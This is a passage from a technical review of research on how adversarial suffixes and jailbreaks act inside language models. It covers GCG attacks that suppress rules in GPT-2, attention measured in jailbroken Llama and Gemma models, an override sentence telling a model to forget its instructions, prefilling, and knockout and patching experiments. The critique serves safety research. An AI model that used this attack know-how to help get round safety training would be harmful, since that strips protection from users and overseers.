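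The theory assumes that a model keeps track of which facts it has derived so far. To look for such a record, Xue and colleagues trained linear probes on GPT-2's internal vectors. A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a property from a weighted sum of a vector's entries. They report that, on DebugML, probes could accurately recover the set of known facts from the deeper layers. Those layers therefore contain the information, but a successful probe doesn't establish that the model uses it the way the hand-built reasoner does.

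The researchers adapted GCG for the attacks. For rule suppression, they picked 100 rules, wrote five prompts around each one, and searched for a single suffix that would make the model skip the rule in all five. They did the same with 100 items for fact amnesia. For state coercion, they searched for a separate suffix for each of 100 prompts.

The expected output for rule suppression matches the theory. If the target is the recipe that turns wool into string, the model should still make the wool and the stick, but not the string or the fishing rod that depends on it. The expected output for fact amnesia matches less closely. The model is supposed to leave out the sentence in which it makes wool but still make string from wool, so it has skipped a line of the derivation without really forgetting the wool.

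Xue and colleagues score these two attacks with a strict measure and a lax one. The strict measure requires the whole expected output. The lax one requires only that the targeted step be missing, so a reply that omits the string passes even if it also claims to make a sheep out of bricks. For state coercion, the reply must begin with one particular absurd derivation.

| Longest chain | Fact amnesia, strict | Fact amnesia, lax | Rule suppression, strict | Rule suppression, lax | State coercion |
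|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | – | – | 0.29 | 0.46 | 1.0 |
| 3 steps | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| 5 steps | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 1.0 |

One-step problems have no intermediate items to forget. The reported uncertainty is 0.03 to 0.05 for every figure below 1. The gap in strict rule suppression between one and three steps could be noise, but the gap between one and five steps probably isn't. Longer chains leave more text for the model to get right after the targeted rule has dropped out.

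The gap between the two measures indicates how selective the suffixes are. With one-step problems, replies in which the rule disappeared but something else also went wrong account for 0.17 of the 0.46. With five-step problems, such replies make up about half of the lax successes. The search does find suffixes that remove one rule and leave the rest alone, but only in a minority of cases.

The lax figures also lack a baseline. A model with 85% accuracy makes mistakes without any attack, and some of those mistakes may be skipped recipes. Xue and colleagues don't report how often the unattacked models skip the targeted rule, so it is hard to know how much of the 0.21 for five-step problems is due to the suffix.

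The results for state coercion were the opposite of those in the one-layer experiments, where the constructed attack never worked and the optimised one worked in 57% to 77% of cases. I would not read much into the perfect score when comparing attacks, because the search only had to work on one prompt at a time, and whenever it failed, the experimenters lengthened the suffix and tried again.

### How far attention on the rule falls

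For each layer, Xue and colleagues take the largest weight that any head gives to any single token of the targeted rule, looking from the last position in the text. They then take the largest such value over 256 steps of generation. The result is a peak, not an average. These are the peaks for six of the twelve layers, from successful rule-suppression attacks:

| Layer | 1 step, no attack | 1 step, attack | 5 steps, no attack | 5 steps, attack |
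|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| 7 | 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.97 | 0.08 |
| 12 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.17 |

The paper describes the effect as most prominent in layers 5, 6 and 7, but the biggest falls in its table are in layers 6, 7 and 8. Counting layers from zero in the text and from one in the table would explain the mismatch.

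These falls are much larger than those in the one-layer models, and dilution by unremarkable tokens can't account for them. When the peak is 0.95, the other tokens in the prompt share the remaining 0.05. If there are 100 of them and a suffix adds 16 more of the same kind, the peak drops only to 0.94. For the same head to go from 0.95 to 0.32 with its match scores otherwise unchanged, the new tokens would have to receive about two-thirds of its attention. Either the suffix tokens match very strongly or the suffix has changed which tokens the head matches, which is possible in a model with several layers.

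It is less clear whether the fall in attention explains the attack's success. The peak is taken over the whole reply, including the point where an unattacked model writes out the targeted recipe, so the fall could be a result of the attack's success rather than its cause. The next section discusses this question along with the paper's measurements on Llama 2. The figures also come only from attacks that worked. Peaks for failed suffixes, or for harmless strings of Minecraft words, would help show whether low attention accompanies a suppressed rule or just the presence of a suffix.

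Xue and colleagues say they used 100 successfully attacked samples, but at a strict success rate of 0.11, 100 successes would take roughly 900 attempts. They don't explain where the extra attempts came from.

### Which words the search picks

The theoretical suffixes for fact amnesia and state coercion have large entries at the positions of the propositions they target. Xue and colleagues take the textual counterpart of this to be a suffix that contains the target's own words, and they measure it with an overlap score:

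overlap = (salient target tokens that also occur in the suffix) / (all salient target tokens)

Salient tokens come from item names, so words such as "I" and "have" don't count. If the attack is meant to make the model forget wool, the only salient token is "wool". The state-coercion target is a sentence that derives gray dye from string, so its salient tokens are "string", "gray" and "dye".

The score is the share of the target's words that appear in the suffix, so a long suffix with a single "wool" scores 1. For state coercion, an overlap of 0.56 means that a typical suffix contains one or two of the three target words.

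To test whether the shared words matter, Xue and colleagues replaced each of them with "and" and ran the attack again:

| Attack and longest chain | Overlap | Original success rate | Success rate after substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact amnesia, 3 steps | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Fact amnesia, 5 steps | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| State coercion, 1 step | 0.56 | 1.0 | 0.02 |
| State coercion, 3 steps | 0.53 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
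| State coercion, 5 steps | 0.57 | 1.0 | 0.05 |

They conclude that real suffixes contain the tokens the theory predicts and that the attacks depend on those tokens. The overlap is real, but it could occur for several reasons even if the theory were wrong.

### Other sources of overlap

The search could use only tokens that occur in the Minecraft data. It could hardly avoid producing item names, so comparing the overlap with chance under GPT-2's full vocabulary of 50,257 tokens would be misleading. If a suffix has *L* tokens drawn at random from *V* possibilities, a given word appears in it with probability

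1 − (1 − 1/*V*)ᴸ

For 16 tokens from the full vocabulary, this is 0.03%. If the Minecraft data contained 500 different tokens (the paper doesn't give the number), it would be 3%, a hundred times higher.

But 3% is far below 67%. The restricted vocabulary inflates any comparison with chance, but it can't produce this much overlap by itself, so the search clearly favors the target's words.

GCG would also favour these words because it searches for a suffix that makes a particular target sentence more likely, and that sentence contains the same words. In state coercion, for example, the model has to write "Gray Dye". Language models tend to repeat words they have recently read, so putting "gray" and "dye" in the suffix is an easy way to make them more likely in the reply, even if the model had learned no rules.

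Fact amnesia has the same problem. In the paper's example, the attacker wants the model to skip making wool, and the target sentence starts one step later, with the model using wool to make string. The word the theory predicts is again one the search is designed to make the model write.

The theory's prediction for fact amnesia is also odd, because the theoretical suffix has a large *negative* entry for the fact. The word "wool" in a suffix would more naturally act as a positive entry, since it is another mention of wool. Xue and colleagues count either sign as a match because they look at magnitude, but the theory predicts a positive entry at the words they found only for state coercion. For fact amnesia, they would need evidence that "wool" in the suffix subtracts from the model's internal representation of wool.

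Other items from the same prompts would be a more informative baseline. If suffixes contain the targeted item much more often than an untargeted item that also appears in the target sentence, repetition alone becomes a weaker explanation.

### What the substitution test can establish

In the table above, fact amnesia with three-step problems appears to succeed *more* often after the substitution (0.25 compared with 0.14). Xue and colleagues describe the substitution as reducing success, so the two rates presumably have different denominators. They say the results come from a sample of 100 attacks but don't specify whether all 100 had originally succeeded.

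The attacks whose words were replaced had probably all succeeded originally, since the appendix defines overlap for successful attacks only. If so, the substitution lowers the success rate from 1 to 0.25 for three-step problems and from 1 to 0.22 for five-step ones. If the rates were shares of all attempts, replacing the words would have helped the attacker or made almost no difference. State coercion doesn't have this ambiguity because every original attack succeeded.

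Some of the suffixes that still worked after the substitution may have shared no words with their target, in which case the substitution left them unchanged. The mean overlap was 0.67, so up to a third of the fact-amnesia suffixes could have had no overlap, which is enough to account for the whole 25% that still worked. The substitution may therefore have broken nearly every suffix it changed.

That result is less impressive if suffixes normally fail after losing a word or two, which they may. *Mask-GCG* (2025) examined which tokens in a GCG suffix matter by learning a mask over them. About 83% were high-impact, and pruning shortened the suffixes by only 7.5% while keeping their success rate. At that rate, two tokens picked at random include at least one high-impact token 97% of the time. Fragility is therefore a serious alternative explanation, although the 83% figure comes from jailbreaks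 rather than Minecraft recipes, and losing a high-impact token may not make an attack fail.

The position of the adversarial tokens can also affect whether an attack works. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) gives an example where the tokens could go before or after the request, both during the search and in testing. The attack worked only when the search optimised the tokens to go before the request and the test placed them after it; the same tokens failed when placed before it. One example can't show how common this is.

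The experiment lacks a simple control, which would replace the same number of *other* tokens in each suffix with "and" and compare how many attacks fail. If replacing "gray" and "dye" stopped far more attacks than replacing two arbitrary words, the target's words would have a special role, but that role might be to prompt the model to repeat them.

### No overlap figures for rule suppression

Xue and colleagues report overlap for fact amnesia and state coercion but not for rule suppression, so the data don't show that adversarial suffixes mention the rule they suppress. DebugML makes the same distinction, claiming only that attention on the rule falls in rule suppression.

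This is a pity, because rule suppression would give the cleanest test. The cancelling row is built from the rule's own propositions, so the suffix should contain the rule's words, but the target sentence doesn't contain all of them. For example, when the attacker wants to suppress the recipe for string, the target describes making wool and a stick but doesn't mention string. If "string" still appeared often in the suffixes, the search couldn't have picked it just to make the model write it.

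The paper prints one rule-suppression suffix, aimed at the recipe that turns a lapis block into lapis lazuli. With the suffix added, the model skips that recipe but still makes a redstone torch, so the attack is selective. The suffix is a jumble of word fragments. It contains "lap" twice, which could well be a piece of "lapis", but also "compass" and several food-related fragments that have nothing to do with the rule. The example fits the prediction, but the authors chose it as an illustration, and a search confined to Minecraft tokens will produce some suggestive fragments even if the prediction is wrong.

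### What other optimised suffixes contain

Suffixes from ordinary jailbreak research are much harder to read. The search that Ben-Tov and colleagues study looks for a suffix that makes the model begin its reply affirmatively, typically by restating the request. That goal doesn't refer to a safety rule, so there is no particular reason to expect the suffix to name one. The suffix also doesn't have to supply the request's words, because they are already in the prompt.

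Zhou, Qiang and colleagues (2023) offer a clearer comparison in *Hijacking Large Language Models via Adversarial In-Context Learning*. They attacked models that learn a task from a few worked examples in the prompt. In one task, the model labels film reviews as positive or negative. The attacker adds a short suffix to each example review so that the model will label every new review positive. Like GCG, the method uses gradients to choose tokens, but it considers the model's entire vocabulary.

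With eight examples in the prompt, the attack cut the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1's accuracy on negative reviews from 81% to zero in one of the two datasets. With two examples, it fell only from 86% to 73%. Zhou and colleagues describe the suffixes as out of place in meaning but not obviously gibberish. The ones they show consist of ordinary words and don't include "positive", so an optimised suffix can evidently push a model towards a target word without containing it.

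One possible reason is that "positive" is already in the prompt, in the instructions and as a label on some of the examples. "Gray Dye" doesn't have to appear anywhere in a Minecraft prompt, so the suffix may have to introduce it. But this doesn't explain fact amnesia, where the targeted item is in every prompt and the overlap is higher than for state coercion. The five prompts behind each fact-amnesia suffix were built around the same item, so its name may be one of the few words that help with all five.

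## Attention measured in chat models during jailbreaks

Xue and colleagues ran a second, much smaller test on Meta's open-weight models Llama 2-7B and Llama 3-8B to find out whether attention behaves in chat models as it does in GPT-2. Like the GPT-2 experiments, this test concerns the literal reading, in which a written rule loses attention. Most other researchers who have measured attention during jailbreaks looked at attention to the harmful request instead.

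### A rule against discussing sweet potatoes

The test has 15 prompts, made by pairing each of three system prompts with five questions. One system prompt tells the model to answer any question about sweet potatoes with "I only know about regular potatoes" and then end the conversation, but to answer questions about oranges normally. The other two rule out cats and snow in the same way. Xue and colleagues chose topics unlike typical safety instructions so that trained refusals would not affect the results.

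They tried GCG on five of the prompts, and it failed to suppress the rule in four. They then appended an ordinary sentence telling the model to forget its earlier instructions and answer the question, which worked on every prompt. All the attention figures come from prompts with this sentence, so they provide no evidence about what optimised suffixes do to a written rule in a chat model.

The figures are again peaks over all heads, rule tokens and steps of generation. These are eight of the 32 layers:

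| Layer | Llama 3, no attack | Llama 3, attack | Llama 2, no attack | Llama 2, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 9 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 0.98 | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| 17 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 21 | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| 28 | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 32 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.47 | 0.31 |

The peak decreases in nearly every layer of both models. Averaged over layers, it drops from just under 0.6 to about 0.3 in Llama 3, and from 0.66 to 0.46 in Llama 2.

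Even when Llama 2 breaks the rule, the peak in layer 17 is still 0.80, so at some point in a typical reply a head gives about four-fifths of its attention to a single token of the rule. That head may have nothing to do with applying the rule. But since the model can fail completely with a peak of 0.80, it is hard to say what a peak of 0.44 in another layer means.

The test also has no harmless sentence for comparison. As with GPT-2, filler text could hardly explain a fall from 0.98 to 0.44, but any instruction at the end of the prompt might, even a request to be polite. To rule this out, Xue and colleagues would have needed to append a harmless instruction and check whether the model still followed the rule.

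### Attention that follows from the reply

A more serious problem is that the rule contains the phrase the model has to write to follow it, "I only know about regular potatoes". The easiest way to produce that phrase is to copy it from the system prompt. Elhage and colleagues described attention heads that copy by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and attending to whatever came after it. Such heads would attend heavily to the rule while the model writes the phrase.

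All three system prompts contain a phrase to recite. If the model breaks the rule and explains where to buy sweet potatoes, it has no phrase to copy, so the peak would fall however the attack worked. Even an attack that cancelled the rule's contribution without taking any attention from it would look like attention suppression when measured over the whole reply. The 15 prompts therefore can't separate cause from effect, and the GPT-2 results have the same weakness.

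Researchers could avoid the problem by measuring attention at the last token before the reply. They could also choose a rule that doesn't supply the reply's wording, such as an instruction to answer in French.

Taking the maximum makes the copying problem worse. If the rule has 20 tokens, each layer of Llama 2 produces 32 × 256 × 20 = 163,840 weights on it over 256 steps, and the table shows only the largest. A head that gives a rule token 0.98 at one step and 0.05 at the other 255 has a peak of 0.98 but an average of only 0.054. A head that gives the token 0.40 at every step has a much lower peak, but its average is more than seven times as high. A single copying head could therefore account for a layer's figure while the layer's other heads behaved quite differently.

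Work on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, gives more direct evidence that compliance affects attention. In *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that harmful words in the prompt received less attention, and those in the reasoning received more, when a jailbreak succeeded than when it failed. They attribute the increase to compliance itself, since a model working on a harmful task keeps returning to the words that describe it. If compliance can raise attention to one part of the text, it may lower attention to another, because the weights must sum to 1.

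### Instructions that compete with other instructions

Research on prompt injection provides better evidence that a written instruction can lose attention before the model replies. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model processes, such as an email it is summarising. *Attention Tracker* (2024) measures how much attention each head gives to the original instruction, with and without an injection. In Qwen-2, some heads gave the instruction less attention under attack, and the heads with the clearest difference were largely the same in three datasets.

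The researchers selected their heads using a basic injection that tells the model to ignore its earlier instruction, yet the same heads stood out for other attacks. That consistency matters because a search through hundreds of heads will find some differences by chance. According to *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026), which builds on the method, the detector needs only a single pass through the model, so it doesn't depend on what the model writes afterward, and copying can't explain the result.

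The original instruction in these datasets describes a task, not a safety rule, so the result supports the literal reading only in a general way. It also doesn't establish that the lost attention makes the model switch tasks. Other heads could first determine which instruction the model will follow, and a head could then attend to that instruction.

Li, Ren and Zhu (2026) report in *Seeing No Evil* that attention to the system prompt was 80% lower in successful attacks on models that take both images and text, though they designed the attacks to have this effect.

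### Attention slipping

The most detailed measurements of attention to the harmful request come from Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*. They divide a jailbreak prompt into the request itself and the text the attacker puts around it. For every head in every layer, they add up the attention weights on the request's tokens, measured from the last token of the prompt as the model is about to produce its first word. They then calculate an attention rate:

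attention rate = (attention on the request with the attack text) / (attention on the request alone)

A rate of 1 means the attack text takes no attention from the request, and a rate of 0.3 means the request has lost 70% of its attention in that head. Such a loss corresponds to the second reading, in which trained refusal fails because too little of the request reaches the end of the prompt. Unlike Ben-Tov and colleagues, Hu and colleagues measure only the attention weights, not the vectors that the heads copy. They measure before the reply begins, so its wording can't affect the result.

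Hu and colleagues ran GCG for 2,000 steps on 100 requests from AdvBench, the collection of harmful requests that Zou and colleagues published with GCG. The targets were Gemma 2-9B, Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. In Gemma 2, the median rate over all heads and layers fell from about 0.8 at the start of the search to about 0.3 at the end. They report a significant fall in the other three models too. They call this fall attention slipping and describe it as universal.

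The suffix was 60 tokens long throughout the search, which partly controls for dilution. At the start, before the optimiser had chosen any tokens, the suffix reduced attention to the request by about 20%. The optimised suffix reduced it by about 70%, so most of the fall depends on which tokens the suffix contains. The control is only partial because GCG usually starts from a row of exclamation marks, which probably attract less attention than ordinary writing. A paragraph about gardening might well reduce attention to the request by more than 20%.

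### How closely slipping tracks success

Attention to the request falls sharply in Gemma 2, but it is less clear that this fall produces jailbreaks. When Hu and colleagues later tested GCG under largely the same settings, with no defence in place, it succeeded on 63% of requests to Qwen2.5 and only 11% of requests to Llama 3.1. They also count Gemma 2 among the models that resist GCG well. Yet all four models show attention slipping. Unless the attention figures include only successful attacks, which the paper doesn't specify, many suffixes must have drawn attention away from the request without getting the model to comply.

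So losing attention may be necessary for a GCG jailbreak, but it doesn't seem to be enough. The next step would be to compare successful and failed suffixes of equal length, on the same requests and within one model. If the successful suffixes had much lower rates, the case for attention slipping would be considerably stronger.

The median rate also treats all heads alike. A head whose attention on the request falls from 0.010 to 0.003 has a rate of 0.3, the same as a head that falls from 0.60 to 0.18, even though the second lost sixty times as much attention. The median can fall a long way because of heads that barely attended to the request before. It could also stay the same while a few heads that matter for refusal lost nearly all their attention on the request. Using the maximum instead would give too much weight to one unusual head.

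Hu and colleagues extended the measurement to two attacks with readable text. AutoDAN refines a prompt that frames the request as something harmless. Many-shot jailbreaking fills the prompt with invented conversations, eight in this experiment, in which an assistant answers harmful questions. Neither attack has a convenient series of prompts running from failure to success, so the researchers made one from finished attack prompts. They replaced random shares of the surrounding text with the letter "x": 100%, 50%, 25%, 12.5% and zero.

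As the researchers restored more of the masked text, the attack success rate rose and the attention rate fell in all four models. But restoring the text also makes the prompt more coherent, and real words may attract more attention than a string of x's, whatever the words are about. If someone masked a harmless story in the same way, the attention rate might well follow the same curve while the model refused every time. The experiment shows that attention and attack success change together when researchers mask parts of an attack, but it doesn't separate the effect of attention from the other effects of masking.

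The same objection applies to two existing defences they examined. Token Highlighter shrinks the vectors of tokens that seem important to a jailbreak, and SmoothLLM combines the model's answers to several randomly altered copies of the prompt. At stronger settings, both defences lowered the success rate and raised the attention rate. An attack that has lost some of its words should work less well and attract less attention, whether or not one causes the other. Hu and colleagues also built a defence that changes attention itself, which is a more direct test of causation.

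### Prompt length and harmless text

Dilution is harder to rule out when researchers compare different attack methods. In *Feint and Attack*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2024) tested five methods on Llama 2-7B and 13B, using AdvBench's 520 requests. For each method, they averaged the attention on sensitive words, the verbs and nouns that express the harmful request. Across the five methods, the lower the average, the higher the success rate. The least successful method averaged 0.0094 and succeeded 29% of the time, while the most successful averaged 0.0053 and succeeded 80% of the time.

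These scores are so low that prompt length alone could produce the difference. If a model spread its attention evenly, each token would receive 0.0094 in a prompt of 106 tokens and 0.0053 in a prompt of 189. Real attention is far from even, but about 80 extra tokens of surrounding text could still lower the scores in a similar way, and methods that place a request inside an elaborate scenario tend to produce long prompts. Pu and colleagues don't describe an adjustment for length. With only five methods, any other feature that increased in the same order would fit the success rates equally well.

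Dilution makes it harder for researchers to tell whether an attack does something special, but it can still be harmful because a model may lose track of a request in a long text. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports that in Qwen3-14B, the ratio of attention on harmful words to attention on the harmless part of the prompt falls as a stretch of harmless reasoning gets longer. Both parts of this ratio come from the prompt, so the reasoning can't lower it just by taking up room. Something else must also have changed, perhaps the query or the length of the harmless part.

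*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports a small experiment with a control that most of these studies lack, a random suffix of the same length as the adversarial one. The researchers ran 128 harmful requests through Qwen 1.8B Chat three times each: alone, with an adversarial suffix, and with a newly drawn random suffix. The eight heads that contribute most to the refusal direction attended mainly to the request when the suffix was random, but much of that attention moved to the suffix when it was adversarial.

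Length can't explain this difference. Arditi and colleagues selected the heads by their contribution to refusal, which makes the result more relevant than an average over the whole model. This selection also connects the second reading with the third, which starts from the heads that help produce a refusal. But the study used one model and one adversarial suffix, which they list as a limitation.

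Readable text is also a useful control, because it could attract attention that random tokens don't. Ben-Tov and colleagues compared GCG suffixes with several other kinds, including random words, historical facts and formatting instructions. The GCG suffixes stood out there too when measured by contribution, but not by raw attention weight. The two comparisons make it unlikely that GCG suffixes work merely by making the prompt longer. Neither comparison covers the hand-written sentence that Xue and colleagues used on Llama or the long scenarios that Pu and colleagues studied.

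### Whether attention weights explain behaviour

Researchers disagreed about how to interpret attention weights well before anyone measured them during jailbreaks. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied small recurrent networks that used attention to classify texts and answer questions. They found that the weights often agreed poorly with other measures of which words had influenced a prediction. For many inputs, they could also construct very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. They concluded that a model's attention weights don't reliably explain its answer.

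In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had constructed the alternative weights one input at a time, without showing that a trained model would ever produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to reach similar predictions with different attention. A simpler classifier guided by the new weights did worse than one guided by the original weights, so the original weights had contained useful information about the words. They also argued that an explanation can be informative even if other explanations are possible.

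Attention weights are practical for jailbreak research because they have the same scale in every model and each one refers to a particular token that a person can look up. Pu and colleagues point out that other internal signals are difficult to interpret and can differ greatly in scale between models. And if no later token attended to the request in any layer, the request could not affect the reply.

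The studies of chat models report partial losses of attention to the request, and the request can still have an effect when its attention weight falls to 30% of what it was. The vector a head copies from the request may be large, as Kobayashi and colleagues' work on BERT suggests, or another head may supply the same information. Information can also travel in stages. The suffix's vectors may already contain some of the request's meaning, so a later head that attends only to the suffix could still obtain it.

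Both sides of the 2019 debate tested attention by changing it and seeing how the predictions changed. Researchers can do the same with a jailbreak by blocking attention from the last tokens of the prompt to the suffix and checking whether the model refuses again.

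## Cutting and restoring the path from an adversarial suffix to the reply

Ben-Tov and colleagues tested GCG suffixes by blocking attention between chosen parts of the text and counting how many jailbreaks stopped working. They also copied the model's internal activity from successful attacks into failed ones to see whether the failed ones would then succeed. Both experiments used Gemma2-2B, a small open-weight chat model from Google. Some of their other measurements also cover Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama 3.1-8B.

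Ben-Tov and colleagues started with more than a thousand suffixes, each of which GCG had optimised against a single harmful request. Most of these suffixes also worked on over 2% of the requests in a larger set, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. The researchers call this share a suffix's universality, which refers to requests and not to models. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) found that suffixes like these fail against many models other than the one they were made for, and that suffixes made for Llama 2-7B don't work reliably even on Llama 2-13B.

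### Attention knockout

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) introduced attention knockout to trace how language models recall facts. The researchers gave GPT-2 and GPT-J unfinished factual statements and blocked the last token's attention to the subject of the statement, a few neighbouring layers at a time. In the middle and upper layers, this lowered the probability of the model's prediction by up to 60%, so the last token evidently gets important information from the subject in those layers.

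Setting a link's attention logit to −∞ before softmax blocks the link by making its attention weight zero. Ben-Tov and colleagues did this in every layer at once, for 1,000 successful jailbreaks. They blocked the link from the suffix to the template tokens and, separately, the links from the suffix to later parts of the text, such as the affirmative opening of the reply. For each link, they measured the share of these jailbreaks that then failed.

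Blocking the link to the template tokens turned nearly all of the attacks into refusals. Blocking the other links did so only occasionally.

Part of this result follows from the layout of the prompt. The template tokens come directly after the suffix, so the suffix can affect them only through direct attention. When that attention is blocked in every layer, the template tokens' vectors are the same as they would be without a suffix, except for the effect of the tokens' greater distance from the request. The model therefore computes the first word of its reply much as it would for the plain request, which it normally refuses. The more informative result is that the jailbreak almost always failed even though the reply's own tokens could still attend to the suffix.

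The experiment also changes two things at once. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026), which applies knockout to a different problem, notes that softmax redistributes the blocked link's weight to the other links. In the earlier softmax example, masking the appended token would remove its contribution and raise the rule's weight from 0.23 back to 0.65. Blocking the suffix likewise restores the attention that the request had lost. The model might therefore refuse again because the request has regained its weight, or because the suffix no longer adds something that prevented refusal.

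A researcher could separate these explanations by deleting the suffix's contribution *after* softmax, which leaves the request at its reduced weight. If the model then refused, the lost weight alone could not explain the jailbreak. Ben-Tov and colleagues' defence against GCG, which a later section covers, comes closer to this test because it shrinks contributions without changing the logits.

### The opening words and shallow safety training

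Blocking the suffix also removes the affirmative opening that GCG aims for, such as "Sure, here is", and removing that opening might be enough to stop the attack.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compared Gemma and Llama 2 models before and after safety training, and found that the training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply. A trained model is very likely to start its reply to a harmful request with "I cannot", and a refusal naturally follows from those words. But if the reply starts with "Sure, here is", the model is already past the tokens where the training has most of its effect. Attackers can exploit this by writing the first words of the model's reply themselves, which is called prefilling.

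Ben-Tov and colleagues checked whether the suffix does anything beyond supplying those words. They blocked the link again and forced the reply to start with spaces, punctuation, extra template tokens or the word "Sure", and nearly all the attacks still failed. When they prefilled an affirmative opening, blocking the link to the template tokens still stopped over 60% of the attacks that had succeeded for most suffixes, more than blocking any other link did.

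So the suffix does more than get the model to say yes. The attacks that still worked don't prove that the suffix has another route to the reply, because prefilling can jailbreak a model by itself, and some of these attacks might have worked without a suffix. In a separate comparison, prefilling succeeded more often with GCG suffixes than with a row of exclamation marks, which also suggests that the suffix and the opening words each contribute.

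The template tokens can influence a reply that has already started because its later tokens keep attending to them. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) suggests that these tokens matter for safety in particular. Partway through a reply, the study inserted the template tokens that normally open the assistant's turn, and it trained probes to tell harmful replies from harmless ones. The probes worked much better on the inserted tokens than on the last word the model had written, and better as the reply grew longer. A single inserted template token was far more useful than a line break. A model halfway through a harmful answer can therefore still represent it as harmful, although this is much harder to detect at the last word it wrote.

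This fits the knockout results. If the model represents a request as harmful at the template tokens, an attack that changes their vectors could weaken refusal at the first word of the reply and for some time afterward. But as with the GPT-2 probes, the model may not use this information.

Safety training also reaches deeper into the reply in some models than in others. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed each of the first 128 tokens in 200 unsafe replies. Between positions 20 and 100, a standard method that trains on pairs of better and worse replies gave a mean suppression of 3.3, averaged over three models. A version that introduced the training examples in stages raised this to 9.0, and the resulting models resisted prefilling better. The standard method still had some effect at these later positions, so "a few tokens deep" describes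 where most of the effect lies, not a sharp cut-off. Models with deeper training might respond differently to the knockout, since refusal would depend less on what happens at the template tokens and the opening words.

### Activation patching

Knockout tests whether an attack needs the path through the template tokens. To test whether that path alone is enough for the attack to work, Ben-Tov and colleagues used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another run.

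They made 300 pairs of attacks on the same request, one that succeeded and one that failed. The failed attack used either a random suffix or a GCG suffix. The procedure was:

1. Run the successful attack and save the output of every attention layer at the template tokens.
2. Run the failed attack, replacing the attention outputs at its template tokens with the saved ones.
3. Let the model write its reply and check whether it complies.

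The patch made the failed attack succeed in most pairs, even though the attack's own suffix was still in the prompt. Extending the patch into the reply raised the success rate slightly, and most of the gain came from the first few tokens.

The template tokens are the same in both prompts, so they start with the same vectors. Each layer adds an attention output and a feed-forward output, and the feed-forward output depends only on the token's own vector. Because the patch replaces all the attention outputs, it makes the template tokens' vectors match those in the successful attack at every layer. The model therefore assigns the same probabilities to the first word of the reply. Later words can attend to the failed suffix but not to the successful one, yet the model still complies in most cases. Most of a successful suffix's effect must therefore pass through the template tokens.

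Patching has the same ambiguity as knockout because an attention output is the sum of contributions from every token the head can attend to. The patch therefore brings in both the successful suffix's contribution and the request's reduced one. The patched run also gives the reply the successful attack's opening words, which may account for some of the restored jailbreaks. The prefilling experiments suggest that these words aren't the whole explanation, but a more direct check would be to add them to the same failed prompts without the patch.

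The suffix's effect may also originate outside attention. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors* used patching on four BERT-family classifiers that GCG had fooled. The adversarial signal formed in early feed-forward blocks at the suffix's own tokens, and attention then carried it to the rest of the text. These models only classify text, so a chat model, which writes replies, may work differently. But if the signal does form in a chat model's feed-forward blocks, neither of Ben-Tov and colleagues' experiments would detect that, because both intervene only once the suffix's information is moving to other tokens.

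### The dominance score

To measure how much each part of the prompt contributes, Ben-Tov and colleagues look at the last template token. Let **y** be the total output of an attention layer at this token, and let **y**ₜ be the part that all the heads together bring in from a group of tokens *T*, such as the suffix. The group's dominance score is

D(*T*) = (**y**ₜ · **y**) / (**y** · **y**)

The score is the dot product of the group's contribution with the total, divided by the total's squared length. If the groups cover every token, their scores add up to 1. A group scores below zero if its contribution points against the total, so another group can score above 1.

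Here is an invented example with two-number vectors. The request and the template tokens contribute the same vectors in both cases, and only the suffix changes:

| Part of the prompt | Vector, ordinary suffix | Score | Vector, GCG suffix | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | (1, 2) | 0.50 | (1, 2) | 0.11 |
| Suffix | (0, 1) | 0.20 | (7, −3) | 0.78 |
| Template tokens | (1, 1) | 0.30 | (1, 1) | 0.11 |
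| Total | (2, 4) | 1 | (9, 0) | 1 |

For the request with the GCG suffix, the dot product of (1, 2) and (9, 0) is 9, and 9 / 81 is 0.11. The request's score drops from 0.50 to 0.11 although its contribution is unchanged. A low score therefore means that the request makes up little of the total, whether because it contributes less or because the suffix contributes a lot. In practice both are probably true, since Hu and colleagues found that optimised suffixes take attention weight from the request, which shrinks its contribution.

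The score also doesn't show what effect the suffix's contribution has. Suppose the second number in each vector is the part that pushes the model to refuse. In the example, the total falls from 4 to 0 because of the suffix's −3. The suffix would be cancelling the request's push towards refusal while leaving that push intact, but the dominance scores alone would make it look as if the request had lost influence.

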